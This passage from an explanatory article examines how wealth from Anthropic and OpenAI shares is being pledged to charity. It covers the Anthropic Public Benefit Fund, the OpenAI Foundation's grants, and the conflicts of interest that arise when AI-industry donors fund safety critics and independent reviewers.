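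The company has also set up its own fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced in October that the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund would receive 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholders' approval. The prospectus records a contribution of 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. But the fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the shares haven't gone to an independent charity. Anthropic chose this form so it could switch between kinds of giving. It says nobody will use the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations, and has promised more details of how it will run the fund.

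Anthropic's board may add up to another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline, which TechCrunch reports is the flotation price. If the shares reached $124.50, 50% above that price, and the board added the full 2%, the fund's stake would grow from 5% to 7% of the company and be worth about 2.1 times as much as at flotation. The fund's future recipients would therefore gain even more from the company's growth than they would from an ordinary gift of shares.

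| Source | Promised | Already set aside | Reached charities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | 80% of their equity, $112 billion at $83 a share | — | — |
| Anthropic's employees | About $23 billion, plus $53 billion in company matches, at $95 a share | — | — |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 2% more of the company for each 50% rise in value, if the board agrees | Shares worth $74 billion, in a fund that Anthropic owns | No timetable yet |
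| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion, with no end date | Stake worth $167 billion at the end of 2025 | $41 million awarded in 2025; hundreds of millions paid in 2026 |

A dash marks a missing figure. Some employees and founders have certainly given to charity before, from their salaries or from earlier share sales.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and later moved most of its work into a company. The nonprofit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024 the nonprofit gave away $7.6 million, about a quarter of it in two AI safety grants. It gave $1 million for a safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 for research at Berkeley on controlling superhuman AI, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I.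 Safety and Health* (2026).

In October 2025 OpenAI completed a reorganisation that gave its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, 26% of the company. OpenAI valued the stake at about $130 billion, and the foundation committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience without saying when it would spend the money. At the end of 2025 the foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). These assets make it the largest American charity by that measure.

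The OpenAI Foundation has spent little of its wealth so far. In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion in grants over the next year. By early December it had approved that amount in eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. A billion dollars is 0.6% of its assets. Private foundations must distribute roughly 5% of their assets a year, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation. If it were, it would have to give away more than $8 billion a year, nearly as much as the Gates Foundation does. It has a practical excuse, since OpenAI's shares don't yet trade on a stock exchange and are harder to sell than Anthropic's.

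The conflict is most direct here because the foundation's board also controls OpenAI. If the directors decided that the company should stop training more powerful models, they would reduce the value of their own charity's endowment. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the grant programme on AI resilience.

The OpenAI Foundation's board can use its power to delay an unsafe model, which no outside donor can do, and that might do more good than any of the foundation's grants. Brian Mittendorf, who studies nonprofit accounting at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that whether OpenAI's product serves humanity is as important as what happens to the money. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He once led OpenAI's research on getting AI systems to do what people intend, and he had warned for years that AI might cause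 a catastrophe. His experience can help him ask better questions, but he can't outvote the other directors.

### Investors who feared what they financed

Tallinn held shares in AI companies long before their founders had billions to give away. In *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, the physicist Stephen Hsu describes Tallinn's investments in DeepMind and Anthropic as early and foundational. Google bought out DeepMind's investors in 2014. In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million.

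This seems to conflict with his view that seeking profit makes an organisation worse at doing good. He justified it by saying that investors could influence a company from inside. But in 2023 he told the news site Semafor that he thought his attempt to steer AI companies towards safety by investing in them had failed. Others who fear AI also defend investing on the grounds that their money replaces money from people who don't care about safety. That argument holds only if the company couldn't easily have taken both.

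Tallinn is the best example of an AI investor funding work that could cost him money. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and through SFF he has kept funding MIRI, whose leaders want governments to stop the development of superhuman AI. He had funded MIRI for years before Anthropic existed, so he had a settled view before his Anthropic shares gave him a financial reason to change it. An employee whose first large fortune comes from Anthropic may have no such history.

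Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round. According to KSL, a spokesperson told the New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid personally profiting from it. Anthropic's value has risen greatly since 2021, so they gave up a large sum. They continue to have a financial interest in AI companies if Moskovitz still owns shares in Meta, which also builds large AI models.

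### The accusation against Coefficient Giving

PauseAI US campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Its executive director, Holly Elmore, has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of not funding the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The accusation appears in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published before the flotation. Transformer, a news site about AI, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

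Karnofsky, who ran Coefficient Giving when it was called Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. When Open Philanthropy announced its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that the two were engaged and that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI. Most people who spent years in such a household would come to see AI developers as well-meaning colleagues.

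There are other explanations for the refusal. Karnofsky was already wary of alarming publicity in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. A funder with that view might reject a protest group whatever shares it owned. Moskovitz has also said that he dislikes answering for controversial grantees. Or the staff may have thought that PauseAI US would achieve little. Any of these reasons would lead to the same decision, so the refusal alone isn't evidence for one over another.

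The funders have mostly responded by giving up the chance to profit. Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their stake, and Coefficient Giving by default donates its own AI and biosecurity shares to charity. This is a good reply to a charge of greed, but a weaker one if Elmore means that friendship and shared opinions determine which groups look sensible to the staff, because donating shares doesn't remove those influences.

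Others worry about future donors. Transformer quotes a prediction from the EA Forum that people in the AI industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". It expects PauseAI, MIRI and a similar group called Evitable to get little of the money from Anthropic's shares. Researchers will be able to check this forecast once employees' grants become public, though gifts from donor-advised funds may never be traceable to the people who recommended them.

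### When a company's staff fund its reviewers

Karnofsky has pointed out a difficulty with independent checks on Anthropic. He led the development of a new version of the company's safety policy, published in February 2026. It recommends that AI developers ask outside bodies with no financial interest in them to review their safety claims. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, is the kind of organisation that might do this. But Karnofsky wrote on LessWrong that many Anthropic employees mix socially with AI safety researchers and "could be a major source of donations" for possible reviewers.

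A reviewer could own no Anthropic shares and still depend on people who do. Suppose the reviewer's group spends $20 million a year, of which Anthropic employees give $8 million. If a damning report led the donors of half that $8 million to stop giving, the group would lose a fifth of its budget. Its managers can foresee that loss even if no donor threatens to leave. Financial auditors have a similar problem because they are paid by the companies they audit, but shareholders can look up the fee. The public usually can't find out who recommended a grant from a donor-advised fund.

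Anonymity could help if it hid donors from reviewers as well as the public, because reviewers would not know whom to please. That secrecy may not last in a small field where reviewers and employees attend the same conferences. A limit on the share of a reviewer's income that comes from any one company's staff would be easier to enforce, but it would force reviewers to turn down money, which some could afford to do only if other donors gave more.

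In the same post, Karnofsky argued on practical grounds for safety measures that companies can keep adding without slowing down. Companies will adopt such measures more readily, so a donor may well get more safety per dollar from them. Critics see motivated reasoning, in which people find good arguments for what already suits them. Whether or not Karnofsky's motives affect his judgment, his approach has a gap, because someone else will have to pay for the work showing that a precaution is essential if it also slows a company down.

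### Safeguards for donors with AI shares

A donor who gives AI shares to a charity no longer profits if their price rises, but part of the conflict of interest may remain. Suppose a malaria charity receives $500 million of AI shares and keeps them. A law that cuts their price by 20% costs the charity $100 million, enough to save 20,000 lives at $5,000 each. A donor who cares about malaria therefore still has a reason to dislike the law. Selling the shares first and donating the proceeds removes this problem, because the value of the gift no longer depends on the company.

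When a politician uses a blind trust, a trustee sells the assets the politician put in and buys others without telling them which. Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer resembles a blind trust only if they don't control the nonprofit and don't know whether it has sold the stake. Since they haven't named the nonprofit, the public can't judge how independent it is. Anthropic's founders have less choice for now, because the lock-up prevents them from selling most of their shares. They would also lose less control by selling later than most founders would. A company the seven of them own holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so they could give away all their ordinary shares and remain in charge.

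Another safeguard is to let someone else choose the grants. Donors with money from Anthropic could use Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation or one of Coefficient Giving's funds. This keeps a donor from personally vetoing grants to the company's critics, but a grantmaker that hopes for another gift next year may still avoid offending the donor. A large irrevocable gift gives the grantmaker more freedom than the same sum in yearly instalments. SFF's method, which lets a single evaluator who believes in a project get it funded, could also help if the donor allows critics of AI companies to serve as evaluators.

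Independence is also hard to preserve when people move between these organisations. Jacob Trefethen left a senior post at Coefficient Giving to run the OpenAI Foundation's work on disease. His experience probably makes him good at the job. But researchers who might criticise OpenAI know that a grantmaker who is independent now could later work for its foundation.

Funders whose wealth doesn't come from AI avoid most of these problems. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Packard and the Omidyar Network, started Humanity AI, a coalition that plans to spend $500 million over five years. "The stakes are too high to leave decisions to a handful of companies," said MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025). Part of the money goes into a pooled fund that Rockefeller Philanthropy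 Advisors manages.

Even these foundations may own some AI shares, because many endowments hold funds that track the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies. Anthropic was due to join the index on 21 December 2026. According to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026), these funds could then put billions of dollars into the company. But the amounts at stake for a foundation are small enough to ignore. If it indirectly owned $30 million of Anthropic shares, the strict law in the earlier example would cost it an expected $30,000, compared with a grant of $10 million.

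Humanity AI's size and aims limit it more than its investments do. It plans to spend an average of $100 million a year. By comparison, Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, roughly estimates that the leading American AI firms' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. The coalition's priorities are democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security. A group that wants to warn of human extinction might fit under security, but most of the programme concerns how AI affects people now.

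Donors without AI shares could still achieve a lot by specialising. If Anthropic's employees pay for technical research that their company welcomes, other donors can move their money to critical audits, campaigns for strict laws and research on how to enforce a pause. If that work is worth doing, an extra dollar should do more good there because fewer other funders will support it. Coefficient Giving and SFF could both make this shift, and how far they do will be better evidence about Elmore's accusation than anything either side has said.

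### What the AI donors say they will fund

The companies' announcements mostly concern people alive today. The OpenAI Foundation's health programme covers Alzheimer's disease, public health data and diseases that kill many people. In May the foundation set aside $250 million to study the effects of AI on jobs and the economy. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 American nonprofits, including arts groups and local newspapers, that share $50 million and may spend it as they like.

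Anthropic has committed $200 million to work on the labour market and $150 million to Claude Corps, which places early-career workers at nonprofits to help those organizations use AI. It has promised $50 million for charities around San Francisco, the first $500,000 of which went to a food bank, a winter shelter and other local groups. Its new fund may make "direct distributions to specific populations", which could mean paying workers who lose their jobs to AI.

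Some of this spending also helps the companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Corps gives at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each and free credits for Anthropic's product. Grants that help people who lose their jobs to AI may make the public more willing to accept the technology. The recipients still benefit, and the OpenAI Foundation lets its community grantees use any company's tools or none. But no comparable programme would pay to slow the introduction of AI, which might also protect workers.

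AI resilience is the OpenAI Foundation programme closest to work on existential risk. It includes making models safer, protecting young users and preparing for natural and AI-enabled biological threats. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says in Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm* that the world's thinking about safety must include "a resilience-style approach", because no company can deal with the new threats alone. Better defences against a pandemic would be valuable no matter who built the AI that made the pandemic easier to start. They also leave OpenAI free to keep releasing models, so a donor with AI shares would be expected to prefer this kind of risk work.

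The employees' plans are less certain and may differ from the companies'. At least 50 current and former Anthropic staff have promised to give away 10% of their income through Giving What We Can, which Toby Ord and Will MacAskill founded in 2009. Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026) reports that the promise at first covered only poverty in developing countries. In 2014 the organisation widened it to improving the lives of others, so members could count gifts to help animals or prevent catastrophes. Dario Amodei joined in 2010 and once explained how he chose to give $10,000 to VillageReach, a charity that helps vaccines reach people in poor countries.

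Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) reports that early employees want to use their wealth to reduce existential risks from AI, that animal welfare is also popular, and that some staff have invited charities to the company's offices to help them plan. The Turkish newspaper doesn't give amounts. La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor the OpenAI Foundation has published detailed plans for its largest funds.

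Charities for living people are preparing for the money as eagerly as AI safety groups. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, raised investment in 2026 to supply many more phones, at about $15 each, so it could enrol people faster if donations surged. The head of Wild Animal Initiative has met a couple of Anthropic employees, but thinks his relationships with the advisers who plan their giving may matter more. According to Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, at least one of Anthropic's co-founders has already chosen a cause, a savings programme for American children.
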